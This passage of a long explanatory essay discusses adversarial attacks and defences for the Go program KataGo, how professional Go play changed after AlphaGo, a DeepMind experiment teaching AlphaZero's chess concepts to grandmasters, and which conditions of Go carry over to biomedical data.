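In a second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against an adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries nearly every time, but the ninth adversary still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

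The third defence tested an explanation from Wu. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer. Wu suggested that the network had learned a local rule for whether a group of stones was safe, and that the rule failed on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a transformer, a type of network in which distant parts of the board can influence each other directly. It won two of three games against professionals, but lost 78% of its games against an adversary the team had adapted to it, even with 65,536 visits a move. The researchers concluded that convolutional networks were not the cause, though a much deeper transformer might behave differently. They suspect the cause is self-play, because a program that plays only itself never faces an opponent that exploits a mistake they share, so training doesn't correct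 it.

Two years later, Morse told Lantz that the most obvious attacks no longer work against KataGo, because its developers have trained it on the positions where it failed, and that Shin's wins did not involve those attacks. He expects that many other weaknesses remain, and says Shin has pointed out moves KataGo recommends that Shin believes are wrong. However, Morse gives no win rates, and KataGo had also resisted the known attacks in 2023 and 2024 until researchers trained new ones. His account is good evidence that a person who copies Pelrine's old method will now lose, but it cannot show how the current program would do against a newly trained adversary.

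### Strong play and correct concepts

The ring attack shows that a program can beat every professional without having the right concepts. Beginners learn early how to tell whether stones are in danger of capture, and Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily teach a novice to defend against the attack. KataGo evaluated the safety of stones well enough to win nearly all its ordinary games, but it failed on a shape that an amateur can handle.

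A wrong rule can give the right answer in almost every position that comes up. Suppose, as an invented figure, that large rings decide one game in 10,000. A program that always misjudges them would lose at most 0.01% of its games for that reason, and its rating would barely drop. But an opponent who can bring about a ring in every game can beat the program repeatedly. The real frequency is unknown, but ring positions must have been rare, since years of public use had not exposed the problem. A medical model that relies on a shortcut can likewise score well on average if the shortcut rarely fails in the cases used to test it.

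This also affects the evidence about Move 37. Several programs that learned from self-play share the ring weakness, so KataGo's agreement with AlphaGo counts for less than agreement between two unrelated experts would. It seems much less likely that the programs all overrate high shoulder hits, though this is possible in principle. A shoulder hit leads to ordinary positions, and self-play would have included a great many of those and their outcomes, but it rarely if ever included a ring under attack. An opponent also needs no special plan to punish a bad shoulder hit, yet Lee gained little or nothing from a reply that KataGo rates as fine.

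Calling Go programs "superhuman" usually means that they beat everyone who tries to win by playing good Go. The adversary's games don't contradict that claim, because the adversary plays bad Go. Morse says that FineArt, a Chinese program, wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals who start with two extra stones. Lee Sedol says in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go* that he has lost to programs even with that handicap. Some people still reject the label because of the programs' failures. Tseng and colleagues cite an online post whose title says there are "(probably) no superhuman Go AIs", because strong human players can beat the strongest ones. That is true if "superhuman" means that no person can win by any method.

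Morse adds that anyone who hunted for Shin's mistakes would find some too, and that KataGo is "just a Go player". The comparison is only partly fair, because a professional who lost a large ring would look for the cause and watch for it in the next game. A fixed copy of KataGo repeats the mistake until somebody retrains it, and Pelrine's win rate depended on that repetition. But neither kind of blind spot makes a player's other moves worse. Move 37 came from an ordinary position with no ring in danger, so its quality doesn't depend on how AlphaGo would have handled one.

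People who learn from these programs still risk copying their mistakes. Morse points out that the ring weakness became famous because it was so easy to understand, and he sees no reason why KataGo's other errors should be easy to understand too. A player who copies a strange move from KataGo may be learning something that professionals missed or repeating one of those errors.

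## How professional play changed after AlphaGo

Professionals began copying the programs almost at once. *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* (Willingham, 2023) reports that Fan Hui said his games against AlphaGo made him see Go "completely differently", and that his world ranking rose sharply afterwards. One player's results prove little, but archives hold the moves of tens of thousands of professional games from before and after AlphaGo. Players are not allowed to consult a program during an official game, so programs can affect their moves only through what they learned beforehand.

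### Openings that professionals took up

In April 2017 Baker and Fan described several of AlphaGo's new opening ideas. Three months earlier, AlphaGo Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, and those games gave players far more to study than the five from Seoul.

One idea was the early 3-3 invasion, in which AlphaGo took a corner but skipped the textbook exchanges that strengthen the opponent's wall of stones facing the rest of the board. This left its corner less secure, but AlphaGo could still escape along the side or finish the sequence later, and the opponent could not prevent both.

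Another was a variation of the Magic Sword, a family of corner sequences so complicated that players named it after a cursed blade. Usually one player gets the corner and the other gets the side. AlphaGo often took territory instead and let its opponent shut it in behind a powerful wall. Most players would have refused this trade, but AlphaGo then placed a stone near the wall, so the opponent had to use a move to reinforce the wall or risk an attack on it. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top professionals, soon tried the variation in a tournament game and won.

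In both patterns, AlphaGo valued the opponent's wall less than professionals did. A wall's value depends on the other stones, so these patterns don't show that walls are overrated in general. In another game, AlphaGo let White have three corners in return for influence over the whole board. Baker and Fan credit AlphaGo's value network with judging a wall's value precisely.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, measured how quickly corner play changed. They defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one quarter of the board and counted patterns in professional games from 2003 to 2021. The most common pattern of the later period had almost never appeared before 2017, but its share soon reached 18.7%, while previously popular patterns rapidly fell out of use.

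### How much better the moves became

New openings are not necessarily better. A team led by Minkyu Shin at City University of Hong Kong measured the quality of 5.8 million professional moves played from 1950 to 2021. The team's paper, *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), covers the first 60 moves of each game. For each professional move, KataGo chose its own move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after either one. This took about 10,000 simulated game patterns per move, or 58 billion in all. The Decision Quality Index is 100 minus the difference between the two chances in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the professional's gives 52%, the professional scores 97.

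Professionals improved little on this index between 1950 and 2016, then improved sharply. After adjusting for differences between players and stages of the opening, the team found that a typical move scored about 0.6 points higher after superhuman programs appeared.

The researchers also identified the first move in each game that created a sequence nobody in the archive had played before. Their Novelty Index is 60 minus the number of that move, so a game with its first new sequence at move 10 scores 50. The index had tended to fall over the decades, because a growing archive leaves fewer early sequences untried, but it rose sharply after 2016–2017.

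Shin and colleagues suggest that novelty may have led to some of the improvement, though they leave the cause open. Their figures support this only modestly. A game's first new move scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves before AlphaGo and about 0.09 points lower afterwards. New moves therefore improved more than familiar ones, but only enough to nearly match them. Each game has just one first new move among the 60, so these moves directly account for only about 3% of the total gain. They could have contributed more by leading to positions that players then handled well.

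In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) scored the first 30 moves of 24,973 major games from 2015 to 2019 (749,190 moves) using Leela Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaGo Zero's method. They compared moves from before and after February 2017, when an update to an earlier program, Leela, gave the public its first Go program stronger than the best professionals. Before the update, the average professional move had a winning chance 2.47 percentage points lower than Leela Zero's choice. Afterwards the gap was 0.76 points smaller, a reduction of about 30%. Over a player's 15 moves, this improvement adds up to about 11 points.

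If the programs caused this, players who used them more should have improved more. The team had no records of who trained with a program, so it compared groups that were likely to differ in how much they used them. Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players, although both groups had followed similar trends before the release. Players in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where the team thought exposure to the programs was lower. It based this partly on Google searches for AlphaGo, which scored 100 in China, 92 in South Korea and 4 in Japan. Google searches are an unreliable measure of interest in China, where the government blocks Google, but the difference between South Korea and Japan is still large.

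The benefit was concentrated in the opening. Younger players' extra improvement averaged 0.203 points a move over the first 30 moves, but only 0.050 over the first 180. If every game had lasted that long, the average for moves 31 to 180 would be about 0.02. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022) also reports that professionals' agreement with a program's preferred moves grew much faster in the first 50 moves than later. Choi and colleagues think programs help most in the opening because players are most uncertain there. But opening positions also recur from game to game, which makes them the easiest to memorise.

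### Copying, feedback and shared habits

Some of the improvement came from memorisation. In the second game of his 2026 match against KataGo, Shin Jinseo played one of the longest and most complicated corner sequences without a mistake. Nate Morse told Lantz that Shin could do this because he had memorised KataGo's answers.

Shin and colleagues argue that memorisation cannot explain all of the improvement. About 40% of professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the remaining moves also improved. Replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choice improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games no longer followed any recorded sequence by move 21.

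These tests show that players were not just reciting whole openings, but players could still have copied smaller pieces, since one corner can be familiar even when the whole board is new. Players can also memorise a program's second choice, or its answer to a common mistake, because the software displays both.

Programs also gave players faster and more exact feedback. Professionals used to replay a finished game together and discuss where the error was. Shin Jinseo said in an interview quoted by Choi and colleagues that these discussions became almost meaningless once a program could show how much worse each move had made a player's position. Morse describes using KataGo to test his own theories. He might expect a different sequence to gain half a point, find that the program's estimate drops by three points instead, and try to work out why. Someone who trains this way can improve by making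 fewer mistakes, without adopting any of the program's new strategies. Choi and colleagues found that the number of moves that lowered a player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points fell by about a third.

The timing offers some support for the idea that feedback from programs helped professionals improve. They could study the Seoul games from March 2016, but their move quality stayed roughly flat until Leela's update eleven months later. It then rose by about 0.12 points a quarter, compared with 0.007 before, which looks more like the result of practice than of borrowing a few ideas. However, the Master games came only a month before the update, so the records cannot cleanly separate the effect of seeing AlphaGo's moves from that of training with a program. The program's strength also seems to have mattered. Choi and colleagues found no improvement after a 2015 release of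 Crazy Stone, an older program that was still much weaker than professionals.

The two studies used KataGo and Leela Zero to score players who train with those programs or similar ones. A player who picks up a program's habits will score better even where those habits make no difference or are mistakes. The programs beat professionals so consistently that their evaluations must usually be better, but the average gain was less than one percentage point, and a fair amount of it could come from copying habits that don't improve play. The estimates also depend on the program's predicted continuation of the game, and a human player may not be able to use such a small advantage.

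Game results avoid this problem because they don't depend on a program's evaluation of moves. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older players in 2015–2016 and 58.5% in 2017–2019. This increase is consistent with the larger improvement in their moves, but young players tend to get stronger with experience anyway. In Choi and colleagues' analysis, better opening moves accounted for only about 19% of the younger group's extra success. The improvement was probably real, but its size is less certain than it appears from the scores.

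The game records are good evidence that experts did not expect some of the programs' ideas, since professionals had almost never played the corner pattern that later became their favourite. The records also show that professionals could adopt such ideas and use them successfully, which is most of what "new but learnable" requires. It is less clear whether the players understood why the ideas worked. In *Article*, a post on a chess forum, Graham quotes Nam Chi-hyung, a Go professor at Myongji University, who says that top players "haven't yet been able to deduce the general principles" behind the programs' moves. Morse thinks opening study now depends more on principles and less on exact sequences. A teaching experiment, like one that researchers ran with chess grandmasters, can test players' understanding more directly by using positions they have not seen.

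The records don't show that any idea was impossible for professionals to learn. They still gave up about 1.7 percentage points per opening move after February 2017, but that could just as easily reflect ideas they had not learned yet as ideas they could never learn.

### Whether play became more uniform

Professionals' corner play became much less varied. In the 2003–2021 games, Choi and colleagues found that the four most common patterns made up 8–13% of the total before 2017 and as much as 37% afterward. A broader measure of concentration rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, equivalent to going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20. The strongest players converged most. In 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of those used by the top tenth of players, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth.

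This can be consistent with the rise in novelty that Shin and colleagues found, because they compared sequences across the whole board, and players can combine a few corner patterns in many ways. Morse says that people learned from programs to break off a pattern at any point and play elsewhere, which would produce new whole-board sequences even if everyone started from the same few patterns.

AlphaGo's effect looks smaller when set against a longer history. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analysed the first two moves of 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. The variety of these moves had already reached its low point in 2012 and rose moderately when superhuman programs arrived. The rate at which players changed their openings from year to year spiked in 2018, then returned to its earlier level. Beheim calls this a modest, short-lived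 disruption, though players may have kept their new openings after the rate of change fell. The first two moves usually just claim corners, so they reveal little about what happens when the opponent invades one.

Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that many players and fans still find modern openings uniform. It also reports that Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, matches AI's choices more than 37% of the time, which means he may still choose a different move in well over half of positions.

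Some lasting changes extend beyond the opening. Cerioli and colleagues measured "tension", or how much a move in one area affects the safety of stones and the control of territory elsewhere. They used KataGo to estimate who would end up with each point, added stones at random, and recorded which estimates shifted together. Tension over the first 200 moves of professional games peaked in 2016–2019 and stayed above its earlier level in games up to 2026. General improvement among professionals is unlikely to explain this, because stronger amateurs produce less tension than weaker ones. But the rise began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo. The researchers note that early programs such as Crazy Stone appeared at about that time, though these were too weak to teach professionals much. Online play and large game databases were also spreading new ideas by then, so AlphaGo probably sped up a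 change that had already begun.

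## An experiment in teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford tried to teach some of AlphaZero's chess concepts to four elite grandmasters, to find out whether experts can learn a program's ideas as well as copy its moves. They first reported the results in a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023). The final version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences and gives the number of puzzles each player solved, where the preprint gave percentages.

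Schut and colleagues write H for everything people know and can do in chess, and M for the machine's equivalent. The two overlap. H − M is the part found only in people, and M − H is the part found only in the machine. Their example of M − H is Move 37. M − H covers anything people do not know yet, whether or not they could learn it. The researchers set out to show that M − H exists in chess and that people can learn some of it.

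### What AlphaZero shares with human players

Much of what AlphaZero learned about chess is familiar to human players. As its network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether a weighted sum of these numbers could recover concepts human players use, such as whether a player still has both bishops or how freely the pieces can move. For many such concepts it could, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. The team also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluations from the number of each type of piece on each side, and the resulting piece values ended up close to the ones beginners learn.

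The weighted sums usually became more accurate over about the first ten of the network's 20 main blocks, then levelled off or got worse. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones.

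The later layers may contain new knowledge, but they could also be turning familiar ideas into a choice of move, or storing those ideas in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect. McGrath and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether people could learn something new from the network, and several of them joined the team that tried to find out.

### Finding a concept in the network

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a concept vector, a direction in the space of activations. The vector has one weight for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position.

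To find a concept that nobody has named, the researchers could not start from positions that people had labelled. They used AlphaZero's search instead. In any position, the search prefers one line of play and rejects others. If some idea explains the preference, its score should be higher along the chosen line than along a rejected one. The team therefore looked for the simplest vector, v, that met this condition:

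minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t up to T

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t steps of the chosen line, z⁻ₜ is the same for a rejected line, and T is the length of the lines. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results to get a score. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights, ignoring minus signs, and keeping it small pushes most of the weights to zero. As written, the formula has a useless solution in which every weight is zero, so a working version must require some gap between the two scores.

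Suppose a tiny network has three activations. Over two steps, the chosen line gives (2, 5, 1) and (3, 4, 1), and the rejected line gives (1, 4, 1) and (1, 6, 1). The first activation is higher in the chosen line at both steps. The second is higher at one step and lower at the other, and the third never differs. The simplest vector puts all its weight on the first activation, so the candidate concept is whatever that activation responds to.

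The actual computation compared the chosen line with several rejected lines that branched off at different points. It skipped pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, and it reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something. The positions came from AlphaZero's games, where two versions of the program chose different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker. Choosing these positions favoured ideas AlphaZero had learned late in training.

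Finding a vector proves little by itself, because some vector will nearly always fit. One of the layers the team searched has 16,384 activations, and comparing a few lines of play sets far fewer conditions. Many of the vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position.

### Filtering for concepts that are teachable and new

To remove these, the researchers first tested whether a weaker network could learn each concept. They gathered more positions in which the concept's vector scored AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected one, and called these positions the concept's prototypes. The weaker network was an earlier version of AlphaZero's network, the latest one whose top move matched the final network's on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to copy the final network's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on the rest.

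Other pupils trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games and improved less. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a pupil played such positions as well as versions of AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. But the pupils that studied prototypes also improved more on random positions, so the prototypes may have been good training material in general, as well as lessons in one concept.

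This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute this to the rule for choosing the pupil, which makes the figure hard to interpret. Some concepts may have failed because the pupil could not learn them, and others because even early versions of the network had already learned them.

The second filter was meant to keep only concepts new to people. The team ran both AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and compared the activations. One comparison used the rank, the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. If one activation were always exactly twice another, the two would add only one direction. At layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5%. The ranks of the raw board positions were almost equal, at 728 and 730,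 so the difference did not come from more varied positions in AlphaZero's games.

The gap suggests that AlphaZero's games contain features missing from the human ones. But we can't tell from a rank what any direction means or whether it helps to win, and two sets of games can have the same rank but vary in different directions. The network learned only from AlphaZero's games, so it may make finer distinctions among positions of that kind. Grandmasters may also understand a type of position well but rarely reach it because they or their opponents avoid it.

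The researchers tested each concept by trying to rebuild its vector from the main directions in the human games, and then from the same number of directions in AlphaZero's games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's gave a closer match however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

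A concept could pass the second filter by a small margin, and AlphaZero's directions had an advantage because the vectors came from AlphaZero's games. Passing therefore means that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of grandmasters' games, but it is weaker evidence that no grandmaster has had the idea.

### How the grandmasters did

All four grandmasters had won world championship titles. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, though the published scores are anonymous. Kramnik had already analysed AlphaZero's games for McGrath and colleagues.

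Each player worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. In the first phase, they solved about four puzzles per concept without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. According to the preprint by Schut and colleagues, the players worked at home, with two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third. A correct move with the wrong reasoning counted as a failure. This guards against lucky guesses but makes the scores depend on the markers' judgement.

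| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | 11 |

The preprint puts the fourth player's final score at 44%, which would be 7 of 16. Either way, that player gained a single puzzle.

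Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put that gain about seven standard errors above zero. Their standard error looks too small, because whole-puzzle changes that follow this pattern and add up to 11 cannot give one below about 0.32. With a standard error of 0.32, the average gain would still be 2.7 standard errors above zero, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. A cruder test that ignores the size of the changes is less convincing. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

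### A concept that one player partly learned

In one puzzle, White has a bishop to bring out on move nine. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square that helps to control the centre. AlphaZero put it on g5, where Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. Compared with the grandmaster's line, Black has gained a free pawn move, but that move weakens the shelter around Black's king.

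The weakness matters four moves later, when Black uncovers an attack on White's queen. In AlphaZero's line, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the values beginners learn. White stands better after the exchange if Black's pawn is on h6, but is losing if it is on h7.

Schut and colleagues accept that provoking a weakness is an old idea, but they think it is new to combine it with a queen sacrifice that helps only in the long run. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards. The player described a plan from another of the puzzles as "not natural".

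The Lichess post questions whether the grandmaster lacked a concept. According to the post, people often know an idea and see it in a position, but miss a critical move further along. On this account, the grandmaster chose the wrong bishop move because they calculated less well than AlphaZero. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) also concludes that the lines engines recommend often exceed most players' cognitive limits, though this applies less to world champions. The objection fits the bishop puzzle well, because solving it depends on seeing that the queen sacrifice works.

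It fits some of the other puzzles less well. In one, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened king, and most players would press the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to c1 and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which Schut and colleagues describe as the only plan that keeps White's advantage. This is more like Move 37, because the hard part seems to be judging that a slow plan is worth more than an obvious attack.

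Even the researchers find it hard to explain what the puzzles for one concept have in common. The bishop puzzle shares its vector with one in which White makes a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn in front of White's king. The researchers describe the shared idea as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends. That description would fit many good chess moves, and they admit that it may not capture the idea fully.

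### A concept that was not learned

The preprint also describes a concept on which a grandmaster did not improve. The concept favours space (room for one's pieces to move) over material (the pieces and pawns themselves). In the example puzzles, AlphaZero advances a pawn to g4 in one position and to a4 in another. Schut and colleagues suggest that some of AlphaZero's concepts may be too difficult for people.

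The test was too short to establish that. Suppose teaching doubled a player's true chance of solving a concept's puzzles, from 25% to 50%. With four puzzles before and four after, the score would still fail to rise about a third of the time. So even if the players had learned all 13 concepts equally well, four or five would show no gain, and the study found five.

### Other explanations for the improvement

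The experiment had no control group, although the researchers had used one when teaching the concepts to neural networks. A second group of grandmasters could have studied ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games before taking the same final test. If they had improved as much, the particular concepts could not have been responsible for the first group's improvement.

The players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that the examples should have influenced grandmasters less than weaker players, because grandmasters already search for non-obvious ideas. However, the final test also came from positions where AlphaZero was using the concepts, and many of the answers went against ordinary principles, so a player who had learned only to distrust the natural move could have done better on it.

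A stricter test would include positions that look similar but in which the idea fails. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, used such positions to test language models. They showed each model four positions that followed from a good chess move and four from a weaker one, and asked for rules that separated the two groups. One rule from Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, checked only that White's queen was on d1 and Black's was on a5. It fitted the examples but was also true of every similar position in which the advantage was gone. Grandmasters are far less likely to make such a crude mistake, but those in the AlphaZero experiment also had only about four examples per concept and no description of what linked them.

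The grandmasters were given different puzzles before and after the teaching to rule out memory. The team divided the puzzles at random, so neither set should have been made easier on purpose. But with four puzzles in each set, one could well be easier by chance, and these differences could not average out across players because each grandmaster studied different concepts.

Later experiments avoid some of these problems. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) divided 30 puzzles into three blocks and gave each player one block without guidance, one with a human explanation and one with an explanation from a language model. The blocks rotated between players, so every puzzle appeared under all three conditions. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), which taught basic chess tactics, compared useful explanations with no explanation and with placebo explanations.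 The grandmaster experiment could have used AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles as a placebo.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero and only indirectly the quality of play. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero's network four times and compared the results in a well-known opening position where experts consider two replies equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the other reply a much higher probability. A player who learned from one of the first two networks would be marked wrong in this position if scored against one of the others. The grandmaster study skipped lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, which should have excluded many positions like this, but a second strong engine could have checked the answers independently.

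The grandmasters probably learned something, since they agreed with AlphaZero nearly twice as often after an hour of study, and on positions they had not seen before. It is less clear whether they learned the particular concepts the vectors represent, and the researchers call the study a proof of concept.

### Why the experiment could not find knowledge beyond learning

The researchers designed the search to find concepts that people could learn. If AlphaZero relied on an idea that its earlier versions could not learn from examples, the teachability filter would have discarded it before any grandmaster saw it. The method would also have missed ideas that no weighted sum of activations can represent.

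The filter is an imperfect guide to what people can learn. Grandmasters might understand an idea that the weaker network failed to learn, because they know far more about chess. They might also fail to learn an idea that the network picked up quickly, because the network trained on the prototypes 50 times and adjusted its weights directly. The grandmasters could therefore have been taught some concepts that people cannot learn. If their scores did not improve, the concept might have been beyond human learning, or it might have been learnable but badly taught.

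To show that people cannot learn one of AlphaZero's ideas, researchers would need to show that the idea helps AlphaZero win and that strong players still cannot use it after long and varied teaching. They would also need many more than four puzzles to detect partial success. Schut and colleagues suggest giving players unlimited time and letting them try their own moves against AlphaZero, so they can see why AlphaZero rejected those moves.

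## Which conditions of Go hold for biomedical data

The first step of the Move 37 argument holds up fairly well, since AlphaGo and its successors found good ideas that professionals had missed. The step from Go to medicine depends on how many of Go's helpful properties biomedical data share. For example, a grandmaster can test doubts about one of AlphaZero's plans by playing a different move and seeing how the program responds, but a radiologist who disagrees with a model's reading of a scan may have to wait years to learn who was right.

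### What AlphaGo could rely on

AlphaGo could easily check an unusual move because Go's exact rules can be simulated perfectly and determine a clear winner for every game. It could also generate as many new games as its hardware allowed, and both players can see the whole board.

A field can have some of these properties without the others. Kohli describes GNoME, a DeepMind system that predicts which materials will be stable. Physicists understand the laws that govern how atoms bond, but simulating them directly takes so much computation that the team trained a network to approximate them. GNoME proposed 2.2 million new materials and predicted that 380,000 would be stable enough to be potentially useful. Laboratories still have to make and test the promising ones. Living cells obey the same laws, and Kohli says future systems may be able to simulate an entire cell.

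The table compares four kinds of biomedical data with Go.

| Condition in Go | Scans | Genomes | Health records | Cell experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | None link an image to the course of a disease | Exact for translating genes into proteins, unknown for most effects on health | None | Known physics, but far too costly to calculate for a whole cell |
| Perfect simulator | No | No, though models predict some effects of mutations | No | No, but researchers can run the real experiment |
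| Unlimited fresh examples | Limited by the number of patients | Limited by the number of people sequenced | Limited to past patients and the treatments they received | Limited by money and time |
| Full information | One part of the body on one day | Nearly all the DNA, but nothing about diet or surroundings | Only what staff measured or wrote down | Only what the instruments measure |
| Unambiguous result | Often an expert's opinion | Clear for some inherited diseases, less so for most common ones | Clear for death, less so for many diagnoses | Often clear, such as whether bacteria died |
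| Cheap check of an odd idea | No, it takes follow-up or a trial | Partly, by editing the DNA of cells | No, it takes a trial | Partly, at days or weeks per test |

Cell experiments come closest to Go, because a researcher can test a treatment nobody has tried before and compare the treated cells with untreated ones. The results may not hold in patients, though.

Health records are the least like Go. They resemble the human games that AlphaGo's imitation network learned from, but there is no way to play new ones. If doctors never gave a certain treatment, the records cannot show how it would have worked, which is a central difficulty in learning sepsis treatment from hospital data.

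Dean explains that MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned to plan in Atari video games without being given the rules. But it still learned by playing, so it needed somewhere to try bad moves without harming anyone.

Many medical models do not choose actions. A model that estimates a patient's risk from a scan is more like AlphaGo's value network, which estimated the chance of winning from a position. It can learn without a simulator if it has enough examples with reliable results. Kohli says protein folding suited AI because it offered a vast number of possible structures, a clear and measurable goal, and decades of laboratory data, but he does not list simulation. The lack of a simulator is therefore a much bigger problem for finding new treatments than for finding new signs of disease.

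### Which later systems reuse AlphaGo's method

Checking a result is easy in mathematics, unlike in medicine. A computer can check every step of a proof written in the formal language Lean, however strange the idea behind it. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) notes that two AI systems, Aristotle and AxiomProver, had each formalised solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Kohli wrote early in 2026 that AI had yet to solve any of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous open questions. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to find a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, and released it that November. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent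 checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

How easily results can be checked also helps explain which of DeepMind's later systems reuse AlphaGo's method. In that method, a network suggests steps, a search tries them out, and the results train the network to make better suggestions.

AlphaProof clearly meets the conditions that held for Go. Google DeepMind (2024) describes it as a language model coupled with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. It tries to prove or disprove statements in the formal language Lean, and trains on each verified proof. People had written too few formal problems, so the team used another model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. That gave AlphaProof millions of problems to practise on, much as self-play had given AlphaGo fresh games.

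AlphaTensor turned the search for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, into a single-player game. According to Google DeepMind (2022), it started without any known methods, rediscovered historical ones such as Strassen's algorithm, and then found faster ones. AlphaDev did similar work on routines for sorting and hashing, two basic software operations. Dean counts AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaChip, which arranges the components of computer chips, as uses of AlphaGo's approach, and puts the improvements they achieved at 5–30%.

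Dean and Hassabis disagree about which of the other systems build on AlphaGo's ideas. Dean writes that AlphaFold, AlphaCode and AlphaEvolve do not seem to, despite their names. Hassabis calls AlphaProof the "most direct descendant" of AlphaGo's architecture, and also lists AlphaEvolve and the AI co-scientist among the applications of AlphaGo's approach. He compares AlphaEvolve's search through computer code to AlphaGo's search for a move, and says AlphaEvolve had "its own Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices.

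Dean is right about AlphaFold's method. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had already measured, and it did not improve by playing against itself. AlphaEvolve is more like AlphaGo because it gets quick feedback, although it searches differently. Kohli explains that language models propose programs, automatic evaluators score them, and the system develops the better ones further. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. Its solutions are programs that people can read, so mathematicians have a good chance of learning from them.

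AlphaGo's success may have persuaded DeepMind to take on scientific problems, as Hassabis says, but that gives little reason to expect AlphaGo's method to work on patient data. The systems that reuse the method all work on problems where a computer can score each attempt. AlphaFold, the biological system people most often cite as AlphaGo's successor, succeeded with a different method.

### The limit set by the inputs

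The information in a model's inputs limits how well it can predict an outcome. If two patients have identical scans and only one later falls ill, a model given only the scans must give both the same score.

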